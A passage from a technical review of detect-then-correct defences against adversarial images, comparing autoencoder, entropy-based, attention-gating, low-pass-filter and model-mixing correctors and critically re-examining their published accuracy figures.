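| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 1.40% | 16.15% | 78.75% | 79.57% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.00% | 16.15% | 77.72% | 78.99% |

The 64-point gap between the two autoencoders under Carlini-Wagner may have less to do with the perturbation than Vacanti and Van Looveren suggest. The pixel-error version scores between 16.15% and 16.59% whatever the attack. If perturbations were surviving the rebuild, accuracy would probably vary more between attacks. More likely, the ResNet could not recognise the rebuilt images at all, because the autoencoder compresses 3,072 values into 40 and loses detail. With a simpler autoencoder trained on pixel error, accuracy was around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The accuracy on clean images rebuilt by the pixel-error version would settle the matter, but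 the paper does not give it.

The classifier also matters a great deal. With a weaker CIFAR-10 network, which classified 80.24% of unattacked images correctly, the pixel-error autoencoder restored accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack to 60.22% and the prediction-matching autoencoder restored it to 75.51%. On MNIST, the two autoencoders were less than half a percentage point apart.

### What the gate would do to clean images

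Vacanti and Van Looveren report no clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 with the gate running. The only clean accuracy they report after correction is for MNIST with every image rebuilt. It is 99.44%, slightly above the classifier's 99.28% without correction, so on MNIST there is no loss of clean accuracy for a gate to prevent.

The gate cannot lower clean accuracy by more than its false alarm rate. Seldon, the company where Vacanti and Van Looveren worked, released an open-source version of the method. Its documentation, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, suggests a threshold that 95% of normal images score below. The gate then flags 5% of clean images, so clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot fall below 88.15%.

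The true figure is probably higher, because correcting some falsely flagged images fixes classification errors. According to the documentation, a clean image can get a high score because the classifier was wrong about it and the rebuilt copy picked up features of the right class.

The 80.48% also probably does not describe the gated system. Seldon's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10* uses the same ResNet-56 and the same two main attacks, and its accuracy of "well over 80%" comes from rebuilding every attacked image. If the paper's figures were calculated the same way, as seems likely, the gated system can get at most 80.48% right, because the unmodified classifier gets 0% right under Carlini-Wagner and so misclassifies every attack the detector misses.

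It is hard to say how far below the ceiling the system would land. The detector's AUC is 0.93 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.89 against SLIDE, too low to guarantee any detection at a 5% false alarm rate. Sharing an autoencoder between detection and correction helps. When a rebuilt copy recovers the right label, that label differs from the attacked original's, which raises the detection score. When the copy keeps the attacker's label, the score tends to be low, but correction wouldn't have fixed that image anyway. MagNet lacked this advantage, because its reformer worked best on the faint attacks its detectors missed.

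The threshold is less helpful, because it will also miss attacks that the autoencoder could have repaired. Suppose clean images are classified correctly after rebuilding about as often as SLIDE images are, at 81.59%. Rebuilding would then turn at least 11.56% of clean images from right to wrong, and each would show the same kind of disagreement as a repaired attack. A gate that flags only 5% of clean images must leave more than half of these unflagged, so its threshold has to be higher than many real disagreements.

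Seldon's example runs the gate on a mixture of 1,600 clean images and 400 attacked with Carlini-Wagner, but it calculates a single accuracy for the whole mixture. Without a defence that accuracy would be about 74.5%, and it could easily rise even if accuracy on the clean images fell. For every image, the software returns the gated label, the undefended label and the label after correction is applied regardless of score, so splitting one batch into clean and attacked images would be enough to calculate the accuracy of all three on each group.

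The score also rises on images with ordinary damage. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to CIFAR-10. Images that the classifier mislabelled because of the damage scored on average 2.91 to 5.87 times higher than images whose label did not change. This suits a gate, because sending an already misclassified image to the corrector does no harm. Vacanti and Van Looveren do not report whether rebuilding the damaged images restored the right labels.

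### When detection makes the answer worse

When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, the Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE attacks cut accuracy on rebuilt images to almost 0%. On CIFAR-10, detection AUC fell to 0.77 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.73 for SLIDE. The remaining detection does harm here in a system that corrects what it flags, because the rebuilt images are almost always misclassified, though Vacanti and Van Looveren count it as a strength.

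The attacks targeted only the label of the rebuilt copy. They barely affected the plain classifier, which still got 90.57% of the Carlini-Wagner images right. Flagging one of these images therefore replaces an answer that is usually right with one that is almost always wrong. If the detector flagged 40% of them, regardless of whether the classifier was right, accuracy would fall from 90.57% to about 54%. Rejecting the flagged images would at least avoid those wrong answers.

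A full adaptive attack on this gate would target the rebuilt copy and also try to fool the plain classifier while keeping the score low. The paper does not include a test of the second part.

Replacing the autoencoder with a version saved earlier in training brought accuracy on rebuilt images back up to 67.59% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 73.87% under SLIDE. Vacanti and Van Looveren propose a weighted vote among several saved versions. However, the attacker in their test had not prepared for the swap. MagNet's random choice among autoencoders also relied on attackers being unprepared, and it failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

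### REAL and the low-entropy signal

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed LID, base a corrector on the classifier's confidence in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*. On clean images, a low-entropy prediction, which gives one class nearly all the probability, is usually right. On images attacked with PGD, however, they found high error rates even where entropy was very low. Across several attacks, higher classifier loss was also associated with lower entropy.

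REAL is an add-on for existing purifiers, chiefly SOAP (2021). SOAP trains the classifier together with a second task that needs no labels. One option is label consistency, in which the classifier should give the same prediction for an image and a transformed copy, such as a rotated one. Another is reconstruction, in which an extra network rebuilds the image from the classifier's features. At test time, SOAP changes the image slightly to lower the loss on the second task, on the theory that this also moves the image back towards its true class.

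REAL adds entropy to this process and puts a gate in front of it:

1. The gate computes the second task's loss and the entropy of the classifier's prediction. If both are below their thresholds, the image passes through unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the corrector changes the pixels to lower the task loss while raising the entropy. This pulls a confidently misclassified image back towards the decision boundary.
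3. The corrector then changes the pixels to lower both the task loss and the entropy, so that the image settles into a class.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to five rounds. They stop early if both measures fall below their thresholds, or if the task loss does and the predicted label has changed.

If L is the task loss and H the entropy, step 2 minimises L − β₁·H and step 3 minimises L + β₂·H. The weights depend on V, the entropy divided by its largest possible value:

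β₁ = α(1 − V)² and β₂ = αV², with α = 0.25.

An image with V = 0.1 gets an entropy weight of about 0.20 in step 2, while one with V = 0.9 gets 0.0025. The strength of the correction therefore varies from image to image, but REAL's gate is still a hard switch because it either applies the correction or skips it.

The corrector relies on the finding that attacked images tend to have low entropy, yet the gate's entropy test passes low-entropy images. If the finding holds, the test will pass most attacked images, and only the task loss can catch them. The entropy test should be more useful against attacks such as DeepFool, which stop just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is less sure of its answer.

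### REAL's detector against detectors trained on FGSM

Ma and colleagues compared their detector with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and EPS-AD, which uses a diffusion model. They trained these three on FGSM alone to test them on unfamiliar attacks. REAL's detector sets its thresholds from the average task loss and entropy of clean images and needs no attacked images.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, REAL's detection accuracy ranged from 82.64% on FGSM to 88.44% on DeepFool. EPS-AD scored 100% on four of the seven attacks but fell to 75.90% on its worst. LID's lowest accuracy was 76.29% and the Mahalanobis detector's was 82.23%. REAL therefore has the highest worst-case accuracy, but it leads the Mahalanobis detector by only 0.4 points. The comparison suggests that a rule fitted on clean data can be about as dependable across attacks as detectors trained on one attack.

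Ma and colleagues do not report false alarms separately from missed attacks. REAL's detection accuracy was between 88.02% and 88.44% on five quite different attacks. This suggests that the detector caught nearly all the attacked images and that most of its errors were false alarms, which are the same whatever the attack. If so, and if half the test images were clean, the false alarm rate would be about 23%.

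A rate that high would not be surprising. A large share of clean images can score above a threshold set at the average clean score, whereas only 5% score above one set at the 95th percentile. REAL also flags an image when either measure is too high, which adds to the false alarms.

### REAL's clean and attacked accuracy

Ma and colleagues used the gate with label consistency but left it out with reconstruction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the task losses of clean and attacked images overlapped too much there. They did not run the same corrector with and without the gate. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The PGD and AutoAttack perturbations have an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

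| Defence | ResNet-18, clean | PGD | AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 95.13% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| SOAP, label consistency | 84.07% | 51.42% | 70.37% | 91.89% | 53.58% | 64.33% |
| SOAP with REAL and gate, label consistency | 78.82% | 62.43% | 70.48% | 91.02% | 58.55% | 66.06% |
| SOAP, reconstruction | 78.10% | 17.29% | 34.15% | 76.67% | 23.46% | 22.40% |
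| SOAP with REAL but no gate, reconstruction | 67.77% | 31.52% | 36.20% | 72.48% | 35.32% | 39.85% |

With label consistency, the gated system has lower clean accuracy than SOAP, which has no gate. On the ResNet-18, it loses 5.25 points on clean images and gains 11 against PGD, but almost nothing against AutoAttack. On the WideResNet, it loses less than a point on clean images and gains 5 against PGD. So the gate may limit the damage from REAL's stronger correction, but it does not restore the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

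Joint training on classification and label consistency causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. Without correction, the jointly trained network classifies 86.42% of clean images correctly, about 4 points less than the ordinary ResNet-18. Unflagged images go to this same network, so skipping correction does not recover those 4 points. Correction accounts for the other 7.6 points. By the bound on clean loss, the false alarm rate must therefore be at least 7.6%, which is consistent with the estimate of 23%.

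Most of those 7.6 points are lost when the corrector starts repeating its steps. Adding the entropy terms left clean accuracy close to SOAP's, at 84.16%, but adding the extra rounds and the stopping rule lowered it to 77.79%. The rule about changed labels may be part of the cause. A new label is a reasonable sign that the correction has worked on an attacked image, but when the gate flags a clean image by mistake, the first label was probably right, and the rule lets the corrector stop as soon as it finds a wrong one.

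Ma and colleagues also tested the entropy steps without a gate. They added one round of the steps to a purifier that uses contrastive learning, a task based on matching altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, the purifier's clean accuracy fell from 74.94% to 64.92%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 18.37% to 31.56%. Losing 10 points of clean accuracy to gain 13 under attack is worthwhile only if attacks are common, so a good detector would help here.

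The detector can also miss attacks. On CIFAR-100, it passed most images attacked with Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool as clean, and their task losses and entropies were similar to those of clean images. Ma and colleagues suggest that these missed attacks are why REAL sometimes did slightly worse than SOAP alone. For example, the WideResNet's accuracy under Carlini-Wagner was 54.65% with REAL and 56.09% with SOAP alone.

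They also added the entropy steps to ADP, a purifier related to diffusion models, and describe no gate in that version. Clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 92.74%, and accuracy stayed above 92% under every attack. The accuracies under attack are probably far too high, because the same comparison lists DiffPure at 88.60% or better under every attack, and DiffPure scored only 42.2% in Dou and colleagues' stronger test. If ADP's figures did hold against stronger attacks, a gate would not be needed to protect clean accuracy.

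Correction is slow. SOAP took 0.69 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and adding REAL raised this to 3.03 seconds because the correction runs in repeated rounds. The low-entropy signal disappears for large visible patches. With a patch covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 36.80% with REAL and 36.50% with no defence. Against an attack designed to target the purifier, REAL's accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 18.70%.

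### Gating attention in a vision transformer

*Diagnose and Defend* (Gao, Kuo and Kothari) puts the correction inside the classifier. It is a Stanford course project and has not been peer reviewed. It is worth examining because the design is appealing but the results, taken at face value, contradict it.

The classifier is ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers. A small network reads the class token after layer 6 and decides whether the image is clean or attacked. If it flags the image, a second small network, the diagnoser, assigns it to one of three groups. Each group has its own correction network, which alters the attention weights in layers 7 to 12. The first six layers and all the transformer's own parameters stay unchanged. Gao and colleagues write that clean inputs bypass the correction, so the model behaves normally on them.

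The table shows part of their results. GN is a noise attack and VANILA another entry in Torchattacks, the software library they used.

| Images | Transformer alone | "After implementing defence" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.13% | 1.56% |
| FGSM | 70.89% | 98.62% |
| PGD | 69.42% | 98.53% |
| BIM | 68.87% | 98.53% |
| GN | 69.61% | 99.82% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.16% | 98.35% |
| DeepFool | 70.16% | 98.35% |
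| VANILA | 70.16% | 98.35% |

Gao and colleagues read the last column as classification accuracy. On that reading, the defence raises accuracy on attacked inputs by 25 to 30 points but reduces accuracy on clean inputs to almost zero. They call this a trade-off and suggest that the detector is too sensitive.

This trade-off would be very strange. The corrected system would classify attacked images better than the transformer classifies clean ones, so the correction would have to repair the transformer's ordinary mistakes as well as the attack's effects, yet ruin nearly every clean image it touched. Needless correction normally lowers accuracy somewhat, but it would not normally lower it to 1.56% in a system that correctly classifies over 98% of faintly altered versions of similar images.

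The figures make more sense if they describe the detector's classifications, with 1.56% as the share of clean images it correctly labels clean and 98.35% as the share of VANILA images it labels attacked. The detector would then flag 98.44% of clean images and 98.35% of VANILA images, so it could not tell them apart.

The counts fit this reading closely. The transformer's baseline test used 1,088 clean images and 1,089 for each attack. If the defence test used the same images, 1.56% corresponds to 17 unflagged clean images, and 98.35% leaves 18 VANILA images unflagged. The detector's validation accuracy of 87.63% is also consistent with this reading. The detector was trained on seven attacks, and if the validation set had seven attacked images for every clean one, labelling every image as attacked would be 87.5% accurate. The paper does not give the actual mix of images.

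Something must have altered the VANILA images, although the name suggests a placeholder that returns images unchanged. In the baseline, the transformer scored 70.16% on VANILA images and 87.13% on clean ones. Perhaps the VANILA images went through a step, such as clipping or saving, that the clean images did not. If the two sets were identical, VANILA would be a decisive case, because no classifier could get 98.35% of the images right and only 1.56% of the same images when they are labelled as clean.

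Accuracy under five other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, is the same as for VANILA in both columns, and the loss is the same to four decimal places. These attacks probably changed the inputs little or not at all, and the 17-point drop from the clean baseline comes from the processing. The paper's text supports this, since it reports the undefended transformer's accuracy as 40.0% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD, far below the 70.89% and 69.42% in the table.

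The losses are the main evidence against the verdict reading. For attacked images they are around 0.97, at an accuracy above 98%. With two possible answers, a correct verdict has a probability above one half and so a loss below 0.69. The few wrong verdicts on VANILA images would need an average loss of more than 17 to bring the overall average up to 0.97, which is hardly plausible. A network with more than two outputs could produce such losses. The paper describes a classifier with 1,000 outputs in its account of the attack experiments, but does not connect it to this table. The verdict reading is still the better one, though only the code could confirm it.

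The gate does not work under either reading of the column. If the column records verdicts, the detector flags nearly every clean image, and the paper contains no measurement of the corrected transformer's classification accuracy. If it records classification accuracy, clean accuracy fell by 85.57 points. In that case, if unflagged images bypass the correction, the detector must have falsely flagged at least 85.57% of clean images.

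### The three attack groups

Gao and colleagues derived the groups on which the correction networks are based from the class tokens of 2,016 attacked images. They reduced each token to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the tokens vary most. They then grouped the results with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. After looking at attention maps from each group, they named one "spatial shifting", where attention moves to irrelevant parts of the image, and another "attention attenuation", where it weakens overall. The third group contains all the other images, including those whose attention looks normal.

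K-means returns three groups whenever it is set to find three, so the groups are not evidence of three kinds of attack. The groups were named by visual inspection. No counts are reported for how often images in the first group actually have shifted attention, or for which attacks fall into which group.

The diagnoser assigned 99.75% of held-out images to the right group. K-means always divides its points with straight boundaries, and the diagnoser receives the same class token that determined the group, so it would learn the grouping rule equally well if the groups were meaningless. The accuracy therefore doesn't support Gao and colleagues' interpretation that a straight boundary can separate the types of disruption.

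The project does not compare three correction networks with a single one, or correct assignments with random ones, so it does not show that specialised correction helps. It also gives no training objective for the correction networks, so it is unclear what "corrected" attention should look like. Repairing attention only when a detector flags an input is still a reasonable idea, but this project provides no evidence for it.

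### Other correctors behind a hard switch

Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, combine two detectors with a second classifier that handles only flagged images. One detector takes the gradient of the classifier's loss as input, because L2 attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where this gradient is large. The other takes the image's pixels as input, because attacks such as PGD often end up far from the boundary but leave more visible noise. For each image, the system uses the result from whichever detector is more certain.

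The pixel and gradient detectors compensate well for each other's weaknesses. Against the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the pixel detector had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while the gradient detector reached 0.98. Against targeted PGD, the pixel detector reached 1.00 and the gradient detector only 0.64. Combining them gave AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00, respectively. Both detectors were trained on attacked images, and the attacks were grey-box.

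The corrector uses the detector to locate the damage. Li and colleagues found that blanking the 5% of pixels with the most influence on the detector cut DeepFool's success rate from 100% to 63.7%. Blanking 10% was less effective, leaving the rate at 78.0%, because the image lost details the classifier needed. They therefore replaced suspicious pixels at random and fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on the resulting images. This copy is more robust than the original but slightly worse on clean images, so they use it only on flagged inputs.

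On CIFAR-10, they report 82% clean accuracy, compared with 86% for the original classifier, and 75% accuracy under untargeted Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0%. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy is 86%, compared with 95%. The table's caption attributes these figures to the whole system, but the text attributes them to the fine-tuned classifier alone. The text is more likely to be right. To lose 9 points on clean images, a gated system would have to wrongly flag at least 9% of them, which would be high for a detector with AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on those images. If the text is right, the results show the effect of correcting every image, and the gated system's clean accuracy is again not reported.

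Kherchouche and Hamidouche (2021) detect adversarial images using natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the pixels of ordinary photographs that a perturbation disturbs. Flagged images go to a denoiser that averages similar blocks within the picture, and a small network sets the filtering strength for each image. The decision to correct is a hard switch, as in one version of DAD.

The system can also relabel a flagged image without repairing it. A class-conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce images of a chosen class, so the system can search for the GAN image in each class that is closest to the flagged image, then choose the class with the best match. This method doesn't use the fooled classifier's answer. It works only if the GAN can produce convincing examples of every class, and the search makes each flagged image slow to process.

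## Soft gates that adjust the strength of the correction

A hard switch applies the full correction to every flagged image, whether the detector's estimated probability of an attack is 51% or 99%. DAD (2022) uses a hard switch. Its successor, DAD++ (2023), uses a soft gate with nearly the same corrector, so comparing the two systems shows the effect of changing the gate.

### A detector adapted on unlabelled images

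Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, set out to protect a trained classifier without using its training data, which may be private or commercially valuable. They build the detector in three steps:

1. They train a second classifier on an unrelated data set, such as greyscale pictures of clothing, and attack it.
2. A small three-layer network learns to tell that classifier's clean images from its attacked ones by their logits.
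3. They attach this network to the classifier that needs protection and adapt it on a batch of unlabelled test images, some clean and some attacked.

The adaptation minimises

L = L_ent − δ·L_div + λ·L_pseudo,

where δ and λ are fixed weights. L_ent is low when the detector's output for each image is close to 0 or 1. On its own, this term could lead the detector to call every image clean, so L_div rewards outputs that average about one half over the batch. For L_pseudo, the current outputs sort the images into two clusters, each image takes the label of the nearer cluster centre, and the detector trains on those labels.

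Nayak and colleagues report that DAD raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. DAD's hard switch lowered clean accuracy much more on other networks and data sets.

### The filter and its radius

The corrector is a low-pass filter. It converts the image into frequency components and keeps only those within a radius r of zero frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry fine detail, including much of a typical perturbation. A smaller radius therefore removes more of the attack but also blurs the picture more.

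DAD chooses a filter radius for each image by trying 2, 4, 6 and so on. At each radius, it compares two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the structural similarity between the filtered copy and the original. The second is the share of ten classifier runs in which the filtered copy keeps the original's label. The runs differ because dropout disables random units in the network. Nayak and colleagues take a persistent label as a sign that the perturbation remains after filtering. The search stops when the share of runs that keep the label reaches the similarity score, and it returns the previous radius, r′.

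The search therefore favours a copy with a different label from the original. This is sensible for an attacked image, but if the classifier was right about a clean image, any different label is wrong. False alarms therefore do more harm with this corrector than with one that only blurs the image slightly.

Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023), in *DAD++*, limit the harm by letting the detector set a minimum radius:

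r* = max(r′, w · p_clean),

where w is the image width in pixels and p_clean is the detector's estimated probability that the image is clean. Every image now goes through the filter, but the filter removes less when p_clean is high.

For an image 32 pixels wide, a p_clean of 0.9 gives a minimum radius of 28.8, which Nayak and colleagues round down to 28. The search stops at half the image width, or 16, so the minimum applies. They observed that the classifier's answer does not change at such a large radius. If the filter is a circle centred on zero frequency, the answer cannot change, because the highest frequencies in a 32 × 32 image are only 22.6 units from the centre and the filter removes nothing. At a p_clean of 0.1 the minimum is about 3, so the searched radius applies for most images, as in DAD.

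By the same geometry, the filter does nothing when p_clean is above about 0.71, and at 0.5 it still keeps at least 79% of the frequency components. Below 0.5, where the hard switch would apply the full correction, the minimum radius limits how much the filter can remove.

The search cannot affect the result when p_clean is above 0.5, so a system could skip it for those images. The published algorithm applies it to every image, which takes up to 80 extra classifier runs for a 32-pixel image.

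### Results with each gate

Nayak and colleagues compared the gates on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and CUB (bird photographs sorted by species). Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by attacked accuracy. Without a defence, attacked accuracy was 0% in every row.

| Classifier's data and attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Hard switch (DAD) | Soft gate (DAD++) |
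|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 93.36% | 89.55% / 35.34% | 91.42% / 33.55% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 93.36% | 92.59% / 32.58% | 92.94% / 33.57% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 70.34% | 65.67% / 32.33% | 67.98% / 32.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | 70.34% | 61.61% / 35.68% | 66.97% / 36.46% |
| CUB, PGD | 75.33% | 63.05% / 30.60% | 70.97% / 28.93% |
| CUB, AutoAttack | 75.33% | 67.16% / 33.41% | 73.30% / 32.81% |
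| CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, PGD | 93% | 83.11% / 50.24% | 91.5% / 48.51% |

Clean accuracy depends on the attack here because the detector adapts separately to each mixed batch. The soft gate has higher clean accuracy than the hard switch in every row. Its attacked accuracy is lower in four rows, by at most 1.8 points, and slightly higher in the other three. It can be higher because the soft gate also filters images with a p_clean just above 0.5, which the hard switch does not filter.

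On the ResNet-50, the soft gate is 8.39 points more accurate than the hard switch on clean images and 1.73 points less accurate under PGD, so its average accuracy is higher unless attacks make up more than about 83% of inputs. The soft gate beats the undefended network once attacks exceed about 3% of inputs, while the hard switch does so only above about 16%.

On CUB under PGD, the detector wrongly flagged 15.95% of clean bird photographs. The hard switch lowered clean accuracy by 12.28 points, while the soft gate lowered it by 4.36. If both gates used the same detector, the hard switch turned correct predictions into wrong ones on roughly three-quarters of the flagged clean images.

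A soft gate cannot make up for a poor detector. On Tiny ImageNet, a detector first trained on greyscale pictures of clothing flagged 28.32% of clean images in the AutoAttack test, and clean accuracy fell from 70.34% to 55.60% even with the soft gate. A detector first trained on colour photographs of house numbers flagged only 1.96%, and clean accuracy was 70.09%. Nayak and colleagues conclude that colour data sets are the better starting point. This advice is useful, but a defender with no labelled examples of attacks would struggle to tell whether a particular detector had adapted well.

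The detection rates under AutoAttack probably understate the share of altered images that were caught. On Tiny ImageNet, the house-number detector flagged only 70.60% of the attacked set. But AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong, and this classifier got 70.34% of clean images right. The detector therefore seems to have flagged nearly every image that AutoAttack altered. On several other data sets, the detection rate matches the undefended classifier's clean accuracy to two decimal places.

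### Other defences on the same network

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 83.53% on clean images and 46.07% under PGD, both lower than DAD++. However, the comparison favours DAD++ because the attacks on it were grey-box attacks, which targeted the bare classifier and ignored the detector and filter. An adversarially trained network has no separate defence for an attacker to ignore.

ComDefend, an always-on purifier that compresses and rebuilds each image, scored 89.5% on clean images and 50.1% under attack. DAD++ scored 2 points higher on clean images and 1.6 points lower under attack. The gate's advantage over correcting every image is small here, though DAD++, unlike ComDefend, needs no training data.

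The filter limits what any gate can achieve with it, since correcting every PGD image on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 would give only 41.06% accuracy. DIDIP, which rebuilds each image by fitting a new network to it, scored 85.6% on clean images and 83.1% under PGD on the ResNet-50. It took about 157 minutes to process 800 images, while DAD++ took 1.7. A gate suits a corrector like DIDIP, which is effective but slow and harmful to clean images. If a hard switch flagged 8.4% of clean images and 91.3% of attacked ones, as the ResNet-18's detector did under PGD, the formula gives about 92.4% clean and 75.9% attacked accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested that combination, and the attacked figure assumes that the attacker ignores both the detector and the corrector.

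### Batches that contain many attacks

In the main experiments, Nayak and colleagues adapt the detector on a batch of clean images and their attacked versions, then measure its accuracy on that same batch. The term L_div pushes the detector's average output towards one half, which is the right proportion for such a batch but would be badly wrong for a service that receives one attack per thousand inputs. A detector that flagged half of those inputs would have a false alarm rate of about 50%.

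The tests on unbalanced batches show some of this effect. When the share of attacks in the batch fell from two-thirds to one-third, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.27% to 7.9% with PGD and from 0.96% to 6.66% with AutoAttack. On CUB, it rose from 3.79% to 22.86% with AutoAttack but fell from 7.25% to 3% with PGD, so L_div does not fully determine the outcome.

The system kept most of its accuracy on clean images when they outnumbered attacked ones two to one. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.63% with PGD and 90.80% with AutoAttack, compared with 93.06% undefended. On CUB with AutoAttack, it fell from 74.0% to 67.37%. But a third of the images in these batches were attacked, which is far more than in ordinary use, and no test used a smaller share.

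Nayak and colleagues also mixed attacks within a batch. On CIFAR-10, DAD++ scored 92.52% on clean images and 32.55% on attacked ones with half PGD and half AutoAttack. With 20% PGD, 40% AutoAttack and 40% BIM, it scored 92.49% and 30.67%. On CUB, the better detector gave about 73.5% on clean images and 31% on attacked ones in both mixtures. They conclude that mixing attacks does not affect the defence, but the evidence is narrower because all the attacks were L-infinity and BIM is nearly the same as PGD. Sparse changes or patches would be a harder test for a filter that removes high frequencies.

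### When a partial correction is worth having

Suppose that a particular detector score means an image has been attacked with probability π. Let a(s) and r(s) be clean and attacked accuracy when the correction has strength s, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The best gate picks the s that maximises

(1 − π)·a(s) + π·r(s).

If accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on attacked inputs both change linearly with the correction strength s, so does their average, which is therefore highest at s = 0 (no correction) or s = 1 (full correction). A hard switch with the right threshold is then as good as any soft gate. A soft gate can do better only if the relationship is nonlinear in a way that lets a mild correction undo much of the attack while causing few errors on clean inputs.

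The DAD++ experiments do not show whether the filter has this property. The hard switch flags an image whenever an attack looks more likely than not, and a stricter threshold would also have raised clean accuracy while somewhat lowering accuracy under attack. Part of the soft gate's advantage may therefore come from applying the correction more cautiously rather than from varying its strength. To separate the two effects, the hard switch's threshold could be set on clean images so that both methods have equal clean accuracy, and their accuracy under attack could then be compared.

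### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

The curve does bend sharply in another kind of corrector. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one on every image and mix their predictions:

P_i(x) = (1 − α)·g_i(x) + α·h_i(x).

Here g_i and h_i are the probabilities that the accurate and the robust model give to class i, and α is the strength of the correction. The system is the accurate model at α = 0 and the robust model at α = 1.

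A single value of α, such as 0.6, can suit both clean and attacked images. For an attacked picture of a panda, the accurate model might give gibbon 100%, while the robust model gives panda 90% and gibbon 5%. The mixture then gives panda 54% and gibbon 43%, so it classifies the image correctly. For a clean picture of a panda, the robust model might wrongly favor gibbon, at 60% to panda's 30%, while the accurate model gives panda 98% and gibbon 1%. The mixture is correct here too, with about 57% for panda and 36% for gibbon.

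This works because the robust model is confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. The relevant measure is its confidence gap, the difference in probability between its top two classes. In the worst case, an attack makes the accurate model put all its probability on one wrong class. That moves the mixture towards the wrong class by 1 − α, while the robust model's gap m moves it back by α·m. The robust model's answer therefore survives whenever

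m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

The gap has to be at least 0.67 at α = 0.6, but only 0.25 at α = 0.8. For any α below 0.5, the required gap would exceed 1, so the robust model can no longer guarantee the answer. Bai and colleagues prove the result for every perturbation within the budget, provided the robust model's answer stays the same and its gap stays large enough throughout.

These gaps come from two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one robust and one ordinary. Under AutoAttack, the robust model's gap averaged 0.774 when it was right, with a median of 0.933. On clean images that it got wrong, the gap averaged only 0.434. The ordinary model's gap averaged 0.998 when it was wrong under PGD, so its confidence does not help detect an attack.

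With no detector and the same weight α for every image, accuracy under attack jumped from near zero to more than 30% as α passed one half, compared with 44.17% for the robust model alone under the same type of attack. Raising α further reduced clean accuracy only gradually. A designer can therefore get most of the protection by applying a mild correction to every image.

### A network that sets the weight

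Adaptive smoothing, the full system, replaces the fixed α with a network that computes a weight α(x) for each image. The network, adapted from the detector branch of Metzen and colleagues, takes features from two layers of each classifier as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, so it serves as both detector and gate.

The gate's task differs slightly from detecting attacks, because the best weight depends on which model the attack targets. If an attacker targets only the robust model, the accurate model usually still classifies the image correctly, because a perturbation made for one network often has little effect on another. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Bai and colleagues attacked mixtures with different fixed values of α, the robust model's weight. The robust model did better on the resulting images when the attacked mixture's α was at most 0.9967, and the accurate model did better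 above that value.

An existence theorem suggests that a perfect gate is possible. If no input lies within the perturbation budget of two examples with different labels, and the networks meet some technical conditions, then some function α(x) makes the mixture right whenever either classifier is right. The mixture would match the clean accuracy of one classifier and the attacked accuracy of the other.

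The proof sets α to 0 wherever the accurate model is right and to 1 everywhere else. This guarantees little, because computing that function requires knowing whether the accurate model is right, which is most of the original problem. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such a function can be hard to find. A theorem covered later, which relates robust detection to robust classification, gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

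Training the network needs more than the usual classification loss. One robust classifier got 93.01% of attacked training images right but only 45.55% of attacked test images. On the training images, then, the robust model almost always looks trustworthy, and the network has little reason to learn when to prefer the accurate one. Bai and colleagues add a loss that compares α(x) with a target α̃, which is 0 if the accurate model should have priority and 1 if the robust one should:

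loss = c₁·CE + c₂·BCE + c₃·CE·BCE.

CE is the mixture's classification loss, BCE is the loss on the weight, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. The product adds a penalty when the weight and the final answer are both wrong. BCE alone would treat all images alike, including those where a wrong weight doesn't change the answer.

### Attacks that follow the gate's gradient

Bai and colleagues tested the network against four attacks. The first is PGD with the gradients of both classifiers but not of the weighting network. The second and third are PGD and AutoAttack with the gradient of the whole system. The fourth adds a component to AutoAttack that is designed to lower α(x), so that the accurate but fragile model dominates. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results for networks trained against different attacks.

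| Attacks used to train the weighting network | Clean | PGD, gate's gradient hidden | PGD, whole system | AutoAttack, whole system | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, gate's gradient hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, whole system | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
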